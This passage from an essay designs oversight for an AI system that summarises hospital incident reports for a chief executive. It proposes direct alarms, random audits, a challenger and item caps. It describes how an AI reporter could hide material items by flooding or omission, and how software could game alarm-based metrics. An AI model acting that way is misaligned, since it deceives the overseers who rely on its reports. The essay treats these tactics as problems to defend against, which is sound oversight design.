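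The nurse may still misjudge a report. Short messages also leave room for more senders. Nautilus Institute's *Axiom 6* (1999) paraphrases Downs as observing that the longer the average message, the fewer people an official can hear from. In seven minutes, the chief executive can read one-minute messages from seven people or two-minute messages from three.

A direct alarm channel can also end the regress. Any ward manager could send a short message to the chief executive's phone, and no other person or AI system could delay, reword or rank it. The ward manager still decides what to send, but has firsthand knowledge and usually no stake in the scheduling software's reputation. Only people should be able to use the channel, because an AI system can send 1,000 alarms as easily as one.

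### Alarms that people stop heeding

Hospitals have experience with alarms that nobody filters. In *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts*, Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues (2025) examined about 1,500 kinds of pop-up warning in the Mayo Clinic's records system, which appeared about 3.7 million times in the first half of 2023. Eleven kinds accounted for nearly half of all overrides. Staff overrode those 11 kinds about 95% of the time, compared with an average of 74.9% for the rest.

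One of the worst warnings prompted nurses to arrange a suicide assessment. It appeared 141,431 times, and nurses took no action 98% of the time. Suicide risk is serious, but the warning was often triggered by an old entry, such as depression, in a patient's general list of problems rather than by the reason for the admission. Another warning, about unverified medications, interrupted doctors who opened a record before the pharmacist had finished with it. They overrode it 99% of the time.

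The pattern extends beyond one hospital system. *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) reviews 44 studies of drug-interaction warnings and estimates that clinicians override 79.8% of these warnings, with individual studies ranging from 55.4% to 95.7%. *Exploring alarm fatigue among clinical nurses through a human factors engineering framework* (2026) reports that intensive care devices sound about 820 alarms per patient per day, or one every 105 seconds, and that more than 80% require no action.

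*Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* (2026) points out that an overridden warning may be a duplicate, or the clinician may have a good reason to go ahead, so an override doesn't prove carelessness. In O'Sullivan and colleagues' review, the share of overrides that were inappropriate ranged from 3.2% to over 90%, and only five of the studies looked at patient outcomes. Override rates are therefore better evidence of how many warnings are useless than of how much harm follows from ignoring warnings.

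Useless warnings accumulate partly because nobody has to justify keeping them. In the hospitals studied for *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* (2026), administrators considered an alert successful if it worked as designed, whether or not anyone found it helpful, and they rarely retired one. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* (2025) describes a medical center that did cut back. Its new system produced 48 alerts per admission, 92% of them insignificant. The center withdrew it and designed a more selective one with 75% fewer alerts, which staff accepted more readily.

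The chief executive's alarm channel could deteriorate in the same way. Another of Downs's laws is that requests for a free service rise until they exhaust the provider's capacity, so the provider unofficially discourages them with delays and long forms. A form would deter a busy ward manager with a real emergency, so a quota would be better. If each of seven hospitals could send one alarm a month, the chief executive would receive fewer than two a week. An eighth alarm should still get through, but its sender should expect to explain it afterwards.

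Alarms can also distort the behavior they are meant to reveal. Prendergast (2003), in *The Limits of Bureaucratic Efficiency*, argues that officials may give in to unreasonable demands to avoid complaints that their superiors would notice. If the group judged its scheduling software by the number of alarms, the software could learn to give the best operating slots to the surgeons most likely to complain. The nurse's random sample would be a useful check because it also covers wards that never raise an alarm.

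### Flooding the principal

A reporter can satisfy a disclosure rule and still hide an item by surrounding it with trivial ones. Suppose the briefing comes with an appendix of 200 one-paragraph notes, five of which describe the material scheduling reports. A chief executive who has time to read only ten notes, chosen at random, will miss all five about 77% of the time, even though the document omits nothing.

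Flooding needn't be deliberate. If a developer has penalized a system for omissions, it may mention everything to be safe, just as the designers of hospital alerts may prefer too many warnings to too few.

The obvious remedy is to cap the number of items the chief executive sees. The reporter could list at most three, in order of importance, and send the rest to an assistant. This brings selection back, but it also makes the reporter's choices easy to test. If the nurse finds that an item sent to the assistant is more serious than the third item on the list, the reporter ranked it wrongly. The page should also state how many items went to the assistant, so that the chief executive can tell when a week is unusual.

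### When the principal is an electorate

Voters who rely on AI systems to learn about a government's record are principals too, and most have less time to spend on it than the chief executive has. One vote rarely decides an election, so few voters have much reason to spend even ten minutes a week checking. But there are many voters, so if 1% of a million each opened one of 1,000 public records, each record would have ten readers on average.

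That works only if something spreads readers across the records, since otherwise most people would open the same few. The harder problem is that a voter who finds an omission has to tell the other 999,999, and the news will reach most of them through the press, social media or another AI summary, each with its own selection rule.

Voters also disagree about what is material, so an omission audit with one standard can't serve both people who care mainly about taxes and people who care mainly about hospitals. Several auditors with openly different standards would suit them better, because voters could follow Downs's advice and choose one that shares their principles or allow for how its principles differ from theirs. Opposition parties already do some of this auditing, though rival parties may both keep quiet about a failure that embarrasses them equally.

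Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, is more pessimistic, arguing that institutions guided by AI will focus on whatever is most visible and lose the ability to work on anything else. In its simulations, humans irreversibly lose control after 15 to 20 years. Safeguards such as public rights to contest decisions delay this to 25 to 35 years but don't prevent it. These figures come from a speculative model, not from observing any government. One of its proposals, protecting the budget for long-term work from being spent on crises, is sensible even on a small scale. For the hospital group, that would mean keeping the nurse's audit time free even in a bad week.

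### A plan for the ten minutes

A combined design should give the chief executive several short items that different people or systems selected. Each week, the nurse uses the protected incident database to read all 25 scheduling reports and a random 75 of the other unused ones, and a second person checks whatever she marks as material. This takes them about two hours, compared with nearly 17 for reading everything. A challenger from another developer searches the reports that aren't about scheduling, since the nurse already covers those that are. The chief executive then does the following:

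1. Read the one-page briefing (three minutes).
2. Look at the selection counts, the number of material scheduling complaints and the result of the nurse's random sample (one minute).
3. Read the original of the worst scheduling report, as chosen by the nurse (one minute).
4. Judge the challenger's one report, if there is one (two minutes).
5. Read and answer a direct alarm, if there is one (two minutes).
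6. Read one unused report that software picked at random (one minute).

The last item will hardly ever be material. It is there to show the chief executive what the briefing normally leaves out. Feedback of this kind helped readers in Jin and colleagues' experiment interpret silence correctly. When a decision about the software is due, the chief executive can spend the three minutes set aside for the challenge and the random report on the opposing cases instead, and an assistant can judge the challenge.

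In the example, this design would probably uncover most of the six omissions. If the nurse recognizes 88% of the material reports she reads, she will find an average of 4.4 of the five about scheduling. The chief executive will receive only one in full, but will see from the count that there are others to ask for.

The sixth omission, the failure of every call bell on Ward 3 one night, is much harder to catch. The nurse has about a 7% chance of drawing the report and recognizing its importance. If the challenger would find it half the time, which is optimistic given how AI auditors performed on clinical notes, the chance that at least one of them catches it is about 54%. If the challenger, like the reporter, treats a broken bell as routine when nobody comes to harm, the chance is still only 7%. The ward manager might not raise an alarm either, for the same reason.

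Some failures would get past every step. If a ward files a double-booked operation under "equipment", the nurse won't find it among the scheduling reports. If ten minor delays outside scheduling add up to a serious problem, her random sample of 75 will include fewer than one of them on average, too few to show a pattern. An incident that nobody records or mentions never enters the process. If the chief executive's written standard is wrong about what matters, the nurse will apply it and set aside the reports the chief executive most needs.

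The plan also uses all ten minutes, and some weeks the chief executive won't have that long. In a week with only three minutes, they should probably read the direct alarm and the original scheduling report and leave the briefing to an assistant, because people chose those two items and the AI system chose everything in the briefing.
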